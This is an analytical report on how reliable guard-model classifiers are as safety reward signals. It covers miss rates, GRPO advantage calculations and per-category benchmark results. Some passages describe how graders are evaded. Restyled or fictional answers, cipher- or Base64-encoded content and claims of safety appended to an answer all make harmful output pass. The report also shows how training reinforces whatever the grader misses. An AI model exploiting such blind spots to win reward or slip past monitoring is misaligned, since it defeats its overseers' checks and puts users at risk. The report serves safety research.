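# Reliability of AI content-moderation classifiers as reward signals in safety training

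## How a moderation classifier becomes a reward

A moderation classifier, or guard model, labels a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe. Developers mostly use guard models to filter what passes between a chatbot and its user, blocking whatever the guard model flags. They now also use guard models in training. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy model, writes answers, each answer gets a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Any model whose verdict produces the score is called a grader, or judge. In safety training, the grader can be a guard model, so that only answers it labels safe earn a reward.

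Much of this method's appeal is that it can score more answers than most teams could pay people to read. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models of 7 and 8 billion parameters this way. Each run produced 76,800 answers to score, and Jev, the commercial judge in the study, cost about two dollars a run. But graders make mistakes, and when a grader labels a harmful answer safe, training rewards the policy model for it.

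### What goes in and what comes out

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early guard model for chatbots that handles prompts and answers as separate tasks and covers several categories of harm. The model produces a probability, which becomes a label once somebody picks a cutoff, such as 0.5.

Newer guard models take more input. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a model that receives a written safety policy, a list of harm categories, the conversation and the required output format. Qwen3Guard outputs a severity label and a category such as violence, sexual content or personally identifiable information. When it classifies an answer, it also outputs whether the answer refuses the request. The severity label is safe, unsafe or "controversial", which covers content that some applications would allow and others would not. Anyone who wants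 a yes-or-no reward from this model must first decide whether to count controversial answers as safe or unsafe.

Some guard models write their verdict as a word, but researchers can still extract a probability from them. Lee and colleagues did this with WildGuard, an open guard model whose output includes the field "Harmful response:" followed by "yes" or "no". They divided the probability of "yes" as the next word by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has probability 0.06 and "no" has 0.54, the probability of harm is 0.10.

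The reward must come from a verdict on the answer, because a verdict on the prompt alone would be the same for every answer to that prompt and could not favour a refusal over a set of instructions. Prompt verdicts can still help sort prompts into harmful and harmless ones, which need different rewards. Models that write out their reasoning before answering produce a third text to check. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, labels the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer separately.

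A preference reward model is a different kind of grader. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the reward model learns to give that answer the higher score. Meta's report on its chat model, *Llama 2* (2023), gives the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Here $r$ is the score of an answer and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding ten to every score leaves it unchanged, so nothing in this training fixes the score at which an answer becomes unacceptable. A guard model can label two harmful answers unsafe, whereas a preference model still ranks one above the other. The usual accuracy figures for preference models measure how often they agree with annotators about which answer in a pair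 is better, not what share of harmful answers would pass as safe. Meta's safety reward model agreed with annotators on 94.3% of the pairs in which they found one answer significantly better, and on 55.3% of the pairs in which they saw hardly any difference.

The remaining option is a general language model instructed to grade answers. Lee and colleagues prompted OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to act as a content-safety annotator and judge whether an answer meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property or society. They required a yes or no reply and specified that a refusal is not harmful. A developer can change such a grader's rules by editing a paragraph of instructions, whereas a guard model's rules are partly built in through its training examples.

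### Misses and false alarms

The standard names for grading errors are a trap, because two groups of researchers use the same words for opposite things.

In moderation, "positive" means unsafe. *TRACE* defines recall as the share of unsafe content that the guard model classifies as unsafe, and precision as the share of flagged content that is actually unsafe. A harmful answer that the model classifies as safe is therefore a false negative. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), some Llama models gave a high risk score of 4 or 5 to web text that human reviewers had scored 0, and the paper likewise counts these errors as false positives.

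In research on faulty rewards, "positive" means rewarded. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 such studies, defines a false positive as a bad answer that earns a reward. In safety training, this is a harmful answer that the classifier failed to flag.

| What happens | Moderation papers | Papers on reward errors | Plain term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader labels a harmful answer safe, and it earns a reward | false negative | false positive | miss |
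| The grader labels a harmless answer unsafe, and it earns nothing | false positive | false negative | false alarm |

So in one literature, a "low false-positive rate" means that the grader misses little harm, but in the other it doesn't measure missed harm. To avoid this confusion, the rest of this report uses the plain terms "miss rate" and "false-alarm rate," as Lee and colleagues do. The miss rate is the share of harmful answers that the grader labels safe, or 1 minus recall. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless answers that it labels unsafe.

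### From human labels to guard models

Safety rewards first came from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard recipe by 2022, developers fitted a reward model to human comparisons and trained the policy model against it. The same year, Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced some of the human labels with a model's judgments, an approach researchers now call AI feedback. Llama Guard, released in late 2023, and its successors were tools for moderation and evaluation, but they assess much the same thing a safety reward has to measure. In 2025 the Qwen Team reported an experiment that used Qwen3Guard as the feedback signal in training.

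The Llama 2 report is unusually open about the grader. Meta trained two preference models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The reward was based on the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw unsafe answers, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it was based on the helpfulness score. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the 0.15 cutoff were unsafe (a precision of 0.89), but 45% of all unsafe answers scored above it (a recall of 0.55).

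The tags limited the damage from the high miss rate of 45%. On a tagged prompt, the safety score still applied to an answer above the cutoff, so a dubious answer could earn less than a clean refusal. Harmful answers to untagged prompts had no such protection. The helpfulness model scored any that were missed, and a clear, complete answer to a bad question may well look helpful. Meta could have caught more by raising the cutoff, but this would probably have meant judging more harmless answers on safety alone.

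Later designs dropped this switch. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, kept a pairwise model for helpfulness but trained its safety reward model on individual answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labeled safe or unsafe. Every training query belongs to either the safety data or the helpfulness data and takes the matching reward, so no cutoff is needed to route the answers. For mathematics and code, DeepSeek-AI used fixed rules because it had seen policy models exploit learned reward models in large training runs. It accepted learned reward models for general queries, including safety, which has no answer key, but used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage.

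Lee and colleagues went further and trained no reward model. Their main reward is 1 minus the probability of harm from an existing judge. Older designs were still in use in October 2026, when Chen, Zhang and colleagues took the safety scores in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* from ArmoRM, a general-purpose reward model.

### One training step in numbers

Most of these recent experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematical reasoning. The policy model writes several answers to one prompt, the grader scores each, and the algorithm compares every answer with its own group. The result of the comparison is the advantage:

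$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a harmful prompt, five of them refusals and three harmful. The classifier labels the five refusals and one harmful answer safe, and the other two harmful answers unsafe. Each safe label gives a reward of 1 and each unsafe label gives 0, so the eight rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The normalized reward is (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58 for an answer labeled safe and (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73 for one labeled unsafe.

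| Answers | Verdict | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if the grader had missed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 refusals | safe | 1 | +0.58 | +0.77 |
| 1 harmful answer, missed | safe | 1 | +0.58 | −1.29 |
| 2 harmful answers, caught | unsafe | 0 | −1.73 | −1.29 |

The missed answer gets the same advantage as a refusal. The error also raises the mean, so the refusals gain less than they should and the two caught answers lose more.

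Using the grader's probability as the reward instead of 0 or 1 changes little here if the grader is confidently wrong. Suppose the refusals score 0.98, the missed answer 0.95 and the caught answers 0.05. The refusals then get +0.59 and the missed answer gets +0.51. If the grader were less certain about the missed answer, that answer would get noticeably less.

The algorithm then updates the policy model. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it multiplies the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one by the advantage of the whole answer. Training adjusts the model to raise the average of these products. Clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio far from 1 in a single update, typically below 0.8 or above 1.2, and a penalty usually discourages drift from the original model. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) point out in *Token Hidden Reward* that the advantage is the same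 for every token in an answer. The harmful instructions in the missed answer are therefore rewarded as much as its polite opening.

Deng and colleagues also give a shortcut for 0/1 rewards. If $q$ is the share of the group that earned a reward, a rewarded answer gets $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and an unrewarded one gets $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. With $q = 6/8$, this gives the example's +0.58 and −1.73. The formula also shows that other groups can produce worse cases than this example.

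If the policy model never refuses a given prompt, all eight answers in the group are harmful. A perfect grader scores them all zero, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal about safety. Chen and colleagues call this advantage collapse, and in a preliminary experiment with 0/1 safety rewards they found that all eight answers were unsafe in half of the groups. If the grader misses one of the eight harmful answers, then $q = 1/8$. The missed answer gets an advantage of +2.65, more than four times its advantage in the first example, and the other seven get −0.38 each. The group now provides a training signal, but only because of the grader's error. Training on it moves probability from harm that the grader catches to harm that it misses, and the group contains no refusal to reinforce.

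Part of that size comes from dividing by the standard deviation, a step that some variants of GRPO leave out. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, says this step may bias training according to how hard a question is, and explains how to turn it off. Without the division, the lone miss gets +0.88 and the missed answer in the first example gets +0.25. The gap is smaller, but each answer is still pushed in the same direction as before.

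### Why a miss costs more in training than in a filter

If a guard model with a 10% miss rate filters a chatbot's answers, about 100 of every 1,000 harmful answers reach users. The filter does not change the chatbot, so the next 1,000 harmful answers will contain about as many misses, as long as people ask the same kinds of questions.

In training, the grader's verdicts on one batch of answers change the policy model that writes the next batch, which the grader then scores. Each of the roughly 100 missed answers can push the model towards writing more answers like it. Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts", errors included.

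A few misses do not turn safety training into harm training. In the example with five refusals, the advantages of the refusals add up to +2.89 and those of the three harmful answers add up to −2.89, even with the miss included, so training still favors refusing overall. But it discourages only the two caught answers and reinforces the missed one. If the grader misses answers more or less at random, the missed answers will have little in common and their effects will largely cancel, but the effects will add up if it keeps missing the same kind of answer, such as one that wraps the instructions in a medical disclaimer.

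## How often graders miss harmful answers

Lee and colleagues tested three graders on hand-labeled answers, and each grader passed about one in nine harmful answers with high confidence. In broader tests, which use labels from other models, one of the strongest guard models missed about 11% of harmful answers, and several well-known ones appear to have missed more than 30%. Most papers report F1 scores instead of miss rates, and a reader can calculate only a range of possible miss rates from those scores.

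### What an F1 score hides

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that are really harmful) and recall (1 minus the miss rate). In counts, it comes to

$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{2C + M + A}$$

where $C$ is the number of harmful answers caught, $M$ the number of misses and $A$ the number of false alarms. Misses and false alarms enter only as a sum, so a grader can swap one for the other without any change in its score. Here are three invented graders, each judging 500 harmful and 500 harmless answers:

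| Grader | Misses | False alarms | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 300 | 4% | 60% | 62% | 0.75 |
| B | 125 | 125 | 25% | 25% | 75% | 0.75 |
| C | 200 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 100% | 0.75 |

As a filter, C would block few harmless answers but let many harmful ones through. Used as a reward signal, it would reward 200 of the 500 harmful answers. A would reward only 20, but it would also withhold the reward from most of the harmless answers, which would probably teach the model to refuse everything.

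An F1 score does limit how bad the miss rate can be. The worst case is a grader like C, whose errors are all misses:

$$\text{highest possible miss rate} = \frac{2(1 - F_1)}{2 - F_1}$$

A grader with an F1 of 0.75 can miss at most 40% of harmful answers. F1 always lies between precision and recall, so if recall is the lower of the two, the miss rate must be above 1 minus F1.

F1 also depends on the share of harmful answers in the test set. A grader that misses 10% of harmful answers and raises false alarms on 10% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.90 if half of the answers are harmful. If only one in six is harmful, its F1 drops to 0.75 because more harmless answers lead to more false alarms, even though its miss rate is still 10%. F1 scores from different test sets are therefore hard to compare, even for the same grader.

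### Detecting harmful prompts is a different task

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested moderation classifiers on prompts. They wrote 1,100 dangerous medical queries on subjects such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose. About 40% of them have a professional or forensic framing, such as a request for help with a toxicology report. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which checks text for harmful content, blocked 506 of the dangerous queries (46.0%) and only 2 of 1,000 ordinary questions from a medical exam. Three open guard models blocked between 1,044 and 1,085 of the dangerous queries and between 38 and 74 of the ordinary ones.

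The endpoint missed 54% of these prompts, but Li and colleagues tested the guard models on the queries alone, so the miss rate for harmful answers could be higher or lower. A carefully worded question about drug interactions can look like something a doctor would ask. An answer that lists doses for killing someone may be easier to recognize as harmful, or harder if it reads like a textbook. Only tests on answers directly measure how reliable a classifier would be as a reward signal.

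Guard models usually classify prompts more accurately than answers when researchers test them on both. In the benchmark *TRACE*, 18 guard models have an average F1 of 75.8 out of 100 on prompts and 70.5 on final answers. Part of this gap may arise because 57% of the prompts are unsafe but only 45% of the answers are. The drop is much larger for some models, such as WildGuard, which scores 86.4 on prompts and 69.9 on answers. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-safeguard scores about the same as WildGuard on prompts, at 87.0, but 81.4 on answers. A developer who compared only their prompt scores would miss this 11.5-point difference on answers.

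### Confident misses on human-labeled answers

The best answer-level evidence with human labels comes from Lee and colleagues, who used WildGuardTest, a test set that the makers of WildGuard released in 2024. After setting aside 100 items for calibration, they had 1,609 answers, 267 of which people had labeled harmful.

Lee and colleagues measure confident misses, a narrower category than all misses. A confident miss is a harmful answer that the commercial judge Jev passes without sending it to a second, stronger judge. Jev gives each answer a probability $p$ of being harmful, and its confidence is the larger of $p$ and $1 - p$. Lee and colleagues set a confidence threshold of 0.93, so Jev passes an answer if $p$ is below 0.07 and flags it if $p$ is 0.93 or more. All other answers go to the second judge.

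At this threshold, Jev refers 19.4% of the answers. To compare it fairly with two open guard models, Lee and colleagues referred the 19.4% of answers that each guard model was least confident about. They repeated the comparison at a referral rate of 30%.

| Grader | Confident misses, 19.4% referred | Confident false alarms | Confident misses, 30% referred | Confident false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
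| Jev | 30 of 267 (11.2%) | 0 | 15 (5.6%) | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 29 (10.9%) | 4 | 20 (7.5%) | 3 |
| WildGuard | 33 (12.4%) | 1 | 26 (9.7%) | 0 |

The differences in the first column are too small to rank the graders. The three are only four answers apart, and with just 267 harmful answers, the uncertainty around Jev's 11.2% runs from about 8% to 16%. All of Jev's confident errors were misses, as were nearly all of the other two graders' confident errors. A newer version of Jev did about the same, with 29 confident misses and no confident false alarms.

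Jev does better when more answers are referred, probably because it is better calibrated. When a calibrated judge gives answers a 20% chance of harm, about 20% of them are harmful. The average gap between the stated and actual frequency of harm was 0.014 for Jev, 0.049 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.056 for WildGuard. But even a perfectly calibrated judge would confidently pass some harmful answers. If it gave 1,000 answers a 3% chance of harm and passed them all, 30 of them would be harmful.

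High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a grader will catch harmful answers either. Lee and colleagues set Jev's confidence threshold at 0.93, the lowest value at which at least 95% of its confident verdicts on the calibration items were correct. On the test answers, Jev decided about 1,300 cases by itself and got all but 30 right, an accuracy of nearly 98%, but it still passed 11% of the harmful answers. Five out of six answers in the set were harmless, so the accuracy figure mostly reflects how Jev handles harmless answers.

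These counts also leave out the harmful answers that a grader passes with less confidence, which matter if there is no second judge. Jev's F1 on this set is 0.768. If F1 was calculated by treating answers with a probability of 0.5 or higher as unsafe, then this score and the 30 known misses imply that Jev missed between 30 and 100 of the 267 harmful answers, or 11% to 38%.

### What a higher threshold costs

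Raising the confidence threshold to 0.99 reduces Jev's confident misses to 1.9% of the harmful answers, or 5 of 267. But Jev then refers 63% of all answers to the second judge, so it decides only 37% of the answers that the developer chose a cheap judge to grade.

The number of extra referrals needed to avoid each miss rises quickly. Raising the share of answers referred to the second judge from 19.4% to 30% adds about 170 referrals and removes 15 confident misses, or one for every 11 extra referrals. Raising it from 30% to 63% adds about 530 referrals and removes another 10, or one for every 53. If the same shares held in one of Lee and colleagues' training runs, which has 76,800 answers, referring 63% would mean about 48,000 calls to the stronger judge, compared with about 15,000 at 19.4%.

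The second judge, gpt-4o-mini, also makes mistakes. Lee and colleagues had people label a sample of answers from the end of training, including 40 in the range where Jev's scores were inconclusive. Of those 40, gpt-4o-mini flagged 7 of the 9 harmful answers and 18 of the 31 harmless ones. A newer OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-sol, flagged 8 of the 31 harmless ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that a wide referral range can replace misses with false alarms, especially if the second judge is weak.

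### Results across many guard models

For a wider range of graders, the evidence is mostly F1 scores. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares guard models on seven English sets of answers. The average F1 score is 62.2 for Google's ShieldGemma-9B, 70.7 for Llama Guard 3, 79.9 for WildGuard and 83.7 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard. The Qwen3Guard average is slightly inflated because, on each test set, the Qwen Team counted "controversial" answers as either safe or unsafe, whichever gave the higher score.

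The differences between test sets are as large as those between models. Llama Guard 4 scores 88.9 on one set and 42.5 on another. By the formula above, its miss rate is at most 20% on the first set but could be as high as 73% on the second. On WildGuardTest, at least, two teams got similar results. The Qwen Team measured an F1 of 75.4 for WildGuard and 69.5 for Llama Guard 3, and Lee and colleagues measured 76.3 and 71.2.

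The report also describes one reason guard models make different kinds of errors. In preliminary experiments, the Qwen Team started with equal numbers of safe and unsafe training examples, then doubled the proportion of safe ones. The resulting guard model was more permissive and reclassified some borderline test items from unsafe to safe. The miss rate therefore depends partly on the developers' choice of training mix, as well as on how well the model can identify harmful content.

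*TRACE* has the most recent comparison. Its 5,000 sets of reasoning and answers, produced from English and Chinese prompts, come from Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and versions of both with refusals suppressed to provide enough harmful answers to study. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, a guard model Alibaba released in 2026, has the best balance on final answers, missing 10.6% of the harmful ones and raising false alarms on 14.8% of the harmless ones. The last column of the table below shows what the other models' F1 scores imply.

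| Guard model | F1, prompts | F1, reasoning | F1, final answers | Miss rate, final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 | 10.6% |
| PolyGuard-8B | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 | at most 27% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 | at most 28% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 19–31% |
| NemotronGuard-8B | 86.0 | 77.7 | 80.8 | 19–32% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 | 30–46% |
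| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.1 | 63.1 | 66.0 | 34–51% |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 70.5 | 63.7 | 63.4 | below 37% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 | 37–54% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 57.9 | below 42% |
| Llama Guard 1 7B | 39.9 | 24.3 | 34.7 | 65–79% |
| Average of all 18 | 75.8 | 66.3 | 70.5 | |

The ranges with a lower limit are for models that tend to miss harm rather than raise false alarms. *TRACE* describes this as their general pattern across the benchmark, and the ranges depend on the assumption that it also holds for final answers. Llama Guard 2 and the ShieldGemma models tend to raise false alarms instead. Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 are a real example of what the three invented graders illustrate. Their F1 scores on final answers are half a point apart, but Llama Guard 2's errors are mostly false alarms, while Llama Guard 4's are mostly misses.

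Neither score is impressive, because with 45% of the answers unsafe, a grader that flagged every answer would get an F1 of about 62. That grader would miss no unsafe answers, but it would be useless for training because every answer would get the same reward.

Some classifiers score poorly because they were built to detect fewer kinds of harm. ShieldGemma, for example, covers only four, while *TRACE* has nine risk categories, including reckless advice about money, medicine or law. Size also affects accuracy. The half-billion-parameter version of PolyGuard scores 68.7 on final answers, while the large version scores 84.2. This is a practical concern in training, where a small grader is tempting because it has to score so many answers.

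Reasoning is the hardest text to judge for most of these models. Even YuFeng-XGuard-8B misses 13.7% of unsafe reasoning and raises false alarms on 15.8% of safe reasoning. WildGuard scores another ten points lower on reasoning than on final answers. Both sets contain almost the same share of unsafe text (46% and 45%), so the mix can't explain the drop. Developers who reward safe reasoning as well as safe answers can expect a less reliable signal.

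### When the yardstick is another model

The labels in *TRACE* come from a majority vote of three large language models, and people intervened only where the models could not quote a passage to support their label. The miss rates above therefore measure disagreement with that vote. They are too low if the guard model and the voting models miss the same harm, and too high if the voting models label harmless answers unsafe.

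Voting by models can work fairly well. The Qwen Team labeled training data for Qwen3Guard in a similar way, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives an F1 above 0.9 for those labels against human ones. But with an F1 of 0.9, the vote could still miss up to 18% of what people consider harmful. That is more than the 10.6% miss rate that *TRACE* reports for its best-balanced guard model, so the vote may be no more accurate than the guard model it is used to evaluate.

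The same problem affects the figures that Anthropic published in October 2026 for Claude Fable 5, one of its frontier models. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system called self-assessment. Right after writing a response, Claude judges whether the conversation involves potentially harmful activity, and if so, what kind and how urgent it is. Users don't see the result, which is used for monitoring and later review. Self-assessment flagged 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

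Self-assessment misses 22% of the harmful conversations that the classifier flags, and 6% of the most serious ones. The lower rate for the most serious conversations is encouraging, but nobody can calculate the true miss rate without knowing what the classifier itself misses. Suppose that all the classifier's flags are correct and that it finds 90% of harmful conversations. Self-assessment would then catch 70% of all harmful conversations if it found none of the remaining tenth, and 80% if it found them all.

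Self-assessment also differs from a reward because it judges whole conversations and can flag one in which Claude refused to help, whereas a grader in safety training must give that refusal a high score. The 78% measures how well a current model notices trouble in its own conversations, which is a related but different skill from noticing a harmful answer.

### The same grader on different answers

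A grader's miss rate depends on which answers it grades, so the rate can change from one set of answers to another even if the amount and seriousness of the harm stay the same.

A change in style alone can make a grader miss more harmful answers. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed the style of the answers in a dataset and found that a grader's miss rate could rise by up to 0.24. An increase that large would take a grader from missing 10% of harmful answers to missing 34%. A policy model's style also changes during training, so a miss rate measured beforehand may not last.

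Adding a sentence to a harmful answer may affect graders less than changing the style of the whole answer. Lee and colleagues added sentences to harmful answers from WildGuardTest, such as an opinion, an appeal to authority or a claim that the content was safe. In 801 cases, this flipped at most 1.7% of Jev's harmful verdicts, and none of the confident ones. They also instructed Jev to ignore whatever an answer claimed about its own safety, which may have helped.

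A fictional style can mislead a grader. In one *TRACE* example, gpt-oss-safeguard labeled an unsafe piece of comic writing safe because it treated the crude content as harmless humor. The same model also made the opposite error, flagging a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice.

A grader's F1 score can also depend on which model wrote the answers. In *TRACE*, Llama Guard 2 has an F1 of 66.6 on answers from the Qwen3 models and 58.1 on answers from the Gemma 4 models, while NemotronGuard scores 79.0 on the Qwen3 answers and 84.0 on the Gemma 4 answers. YuFeng-XGuard-8B and Qwen3Guard-8B score about the same on both. The amount of harm may differ between the two groups of answers, which would shift every F1 score somewhat, but this alone seems unlikely to explain why Llama Guard 2 does worse on the Gemma 4 answers and NemotronGuard does better.

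The largest drop in *TRACE* comes from encoded text. Some of its prompts hide the request in a simple cipher or in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. On final answers to these prompts, the F1 of YuFeng-XGuard-8B falls from 86.1 to 35.2, and that of Qwen3Guard-8B from 83.6 to 5.7. Llama Guard 2, which flags far too much on the benchmark as a whole, scores higher than both, at 41.1.

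## Sexual, violent and private-data content

Few published tests report misses separately for each kind of harm. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed one, compares three guard models with expert labels on Arabic answers in 12 harm categories. Qwen3Guard missed 11% of the unsafe answers on sexual content, 17% on violent crimes and 8% on private data. Llama Guard 4 missed 69%, 80% and 88%, respectively. Each figure is based on only 45 to 60 unsafe answers, and the choice of answers probably makes Qwen3Guard look better than it is.

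### How guard models divide up harm

Guard models sort unsafe text into categories, but their developers define those categories differently. OpenAI describes its moderation endpoint's categories in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), and the Qwen Team lists its own in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard follow a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks.

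| Content | OpenAI moderation | Qwen3Guard | Llama Guard 4, PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erotica about adults | sexual | sexual content or sexual acts | sexual content |
| Sexual assault, trafficking | no separate category | sexual content or sexual acts | sex-related crimes |
| Sexual content about minors | sexual/minors | no separate category | child sexual exploitation |
| Instructions for violence | illicit/violent | violent | violent crimes; indiscriminate weapons |
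| Threats | harassment/threatening; hate/threatening | unethical acts | no separate category |
| Depictions of violence | violence; violence/graphic | violent | no separate category |
| Personal information | no category | personally identifiable information | privacy |

Choosing the wrong category of harm often doesn't change the reward. If a guard model labels a rape scene "violent" instead of "sexual", the answer still counts as unsafe and earns no reward. The Qwen Team's confusion matrices show how often Qwen3Guard chose each label for unsafe prompts and answers that people had sorted by category. The model did well on most categories and worst on copyright, which is rare. But because every item was unsafe, the matrices only show how well the model tells one harm from another. A model could do this very well and still pass many harmful answers as safe.

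When a developer penalizes some categories and ignores others, harmful content is missed if the classifier puts it in an ignored category. For example, a company training a model to write adult fiction might ignore the "sexual" label. With Qwen3Guard, this would also let through descriptions of rape and incest, which the same category covers, and probably sexual content about minors, which has no category of its own. The MLCommons list lets the company ignore erotica alone, but the guard model must then distinguish erotica from child exploitation, and any child exploitation it labels as erotica would earn a reward.

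This distinction is hard enough that Abdelnasser and colleagues gave it a separate step when they built their benchmark. They had two strong general models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, classify prompts. Whenever a model put a prompt in a broad sexual category, they asked it again with instructions for separating erotica, sexual crime and child exploitation. People then checked the category.

### Misses and false alarms in each category

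Abdelnasser and colleagues gave harmful prompts to three Arabic language models, ALLaM 2, Fanar 2 and Karnak 1. They sampled 1,440 answers, 120 for each category. Two experts labeled every answer and agreed on 86% of them, and a third settled the rest. Most of the prompts were in regional dialects, but the models wrote 98% of their answers in Modern Standard Arabic, so the test covers little besides formal Arabic.

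The number of false alarms follows from the recall and accuracy that the paper reports for each guard model and category. In the sexual content category, 45 answers were unsafe and 75 were safe. Qwen3Guard caught 40 of the unsafe answers. Its accuracy of 79.2% means that 95 of its 120 verdicts were correct, so it judged 55 safe answers correctly and raised false alarms on the other 20. The same calculation gives 2 false alarms for Llama Guard 4, which caught 14 unsafe answers, and 3 for PolyGuard, which caught 4. Across all 12 categories, the correct verdicts calculated this way add up to the totals that the paper reports for the three models (1,220, 941 and 850).

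The table gives the misses with their rates and 95% intervals, followed by the false alarms.

| Category (unsafe / safe answers) | Qwen3Guard: misses | False alarms | Llama Guard 4: misses | False alarms | PolyGuard: misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content (45 / 75) | 5 (11%, 5–24%) | 20 | 31 (69%, 54–81%) | 2 | 41 (91%, 79–97%) | 3 |
| Sex-related crimes (33 / 87) | 0 (0%, 0–10%) | 27 | 29 (88%, 73–95%) | 3 | 32 (97%, 85–99.5%) | 2 |
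| Child sexual exploitation (33 / 87) | 4 (12%, 5–27%) | 31 | 20 (61%, 44–75%) | 9 | 30 (91%, 76–97%) | 2 |
| Violent crimes (60 / 60) | 10 (17%, 9–28%) | 10 | 48 (80%, 68–88%) | 3 | 55 (92%, 82–96%) | 1 |
| Privacy (49 / 71) | 4 (8%, 3–19%) | 15 | 43 (88%, 76–94%) | 5 | 45 (92%, 81–97%) | 2 |

A developer would see different rates in ordinary output, because Abdelnasser and colleagues aimed for a sample in which at least one guard model had flagged about half of the answers, so that it would include enough unsafe ones. Qwen3Guard flagged exactly 60 of the 120 answers (correct flags plus false alarms) in 11 of the 12 categories, so its flags seem to have determined most of that half. The sample may therefore contain very few harmful answers that another guard model caught and Qwen3Guard missed, which would bias the comparison in Qwen3Guard's favor.

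The sample also understates the share of unsafe answers that Qwen3Guard misses. Qwen3Guard flagged 50% of the sample, but it flags about 10% of all answers to the sexual content prompts across the three Arabic models. At the 10% rate, it would flag 100 of 1,000 answers. If two thirds of those were unsafe, as in the sample, it would catch 67 unsafe answers. In the sample, 5 of the 60 unflagged answers were unsafe, and at that rate the 900 unflagged answers would include another 75. Qwen3Guard would then miss 75 of 142 unsafe answers, or 53%, and its false-alarm rate would drop from 27% to 4%.

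The same calculation gives a miss rate of just under 60% for violent crimes and for private data. These corrected figures are very rough. The interval for sexual content, based on only five misses, runs from about 33% to 71%, and a few labeling mistakes among the unflagged answers would change the result greatly. Still, the corrected figures are more relevant to training, where the grader scores whatever the policy model writes and most of it may be harmless.

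Qwen3Guard's results also depend on how a developer treats its "controversial" label, which Abdelnasser and colleagues counted as unsafe. Over the whole benchmark, 56% of the answers that Qwen3Guard flagged were "controversial" rather than "unsafe". If a developer rewarded those answers as safe, the miss rates could be much higher than those in the table.

PolyGuard's results are harder to believe. It caught 41 of the 610 unsafe answers in the full sample, a miss rate of 93%. Yet the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports an F1 of 77.2 for PolyGuard on a different set of Arabic answers, level with Qwen3Guard's. A grader with that score can miss at most 37% of the unsafe answers. PolyGuard's developers built that test by translating WildGuard's data, which was also the source of PolyGuard's training examples, so the test may favor PolyGuard. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The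 two tests may define harm differently, or PolyGuard may not have run properly on one of them.

The choice of grader can reverse a safety ranking. Qwen3Guard flagged 19.8% of all Karnak 1 answers and 4.4% of all ALLaM 2 answers. PolyGuard flagged 0.8% of Karnak 1's and 2.0% of ALLaM 2's, which would make Karnak 1 the safer model.

Combining the three guard models worked less well than using the best one alone. When two of the three had to flag an answer for it to count as unsafe, the combination caught 17 of the 45 unsafe answers on sexual content and 10 of the 49 on private data. Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard passed so many unsafe answers that they usually outvoted Qwen3Guard.

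### Sexual content

Whether erotica counts as harmful depends on the application, so a grader needs a written policy, or at least a clear choice of categories. OpenAI's "sexual" category covers content meant to arouse and the promotion of sexual services, but excludes sex education and wellness, so the grader must judge a passage's purpose. Qwen3Guard's category is wider and includes any sexual "references" featuring individuals. A frank answer about contraception might or might not meet that definition.

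For sexual crime, the grader has to check for consent and determine whether the answer describes an assault, condemns one or helps somebody commit one. For content about minors, the deciding fact is age, which a story may state, imply through a school year or leave out.

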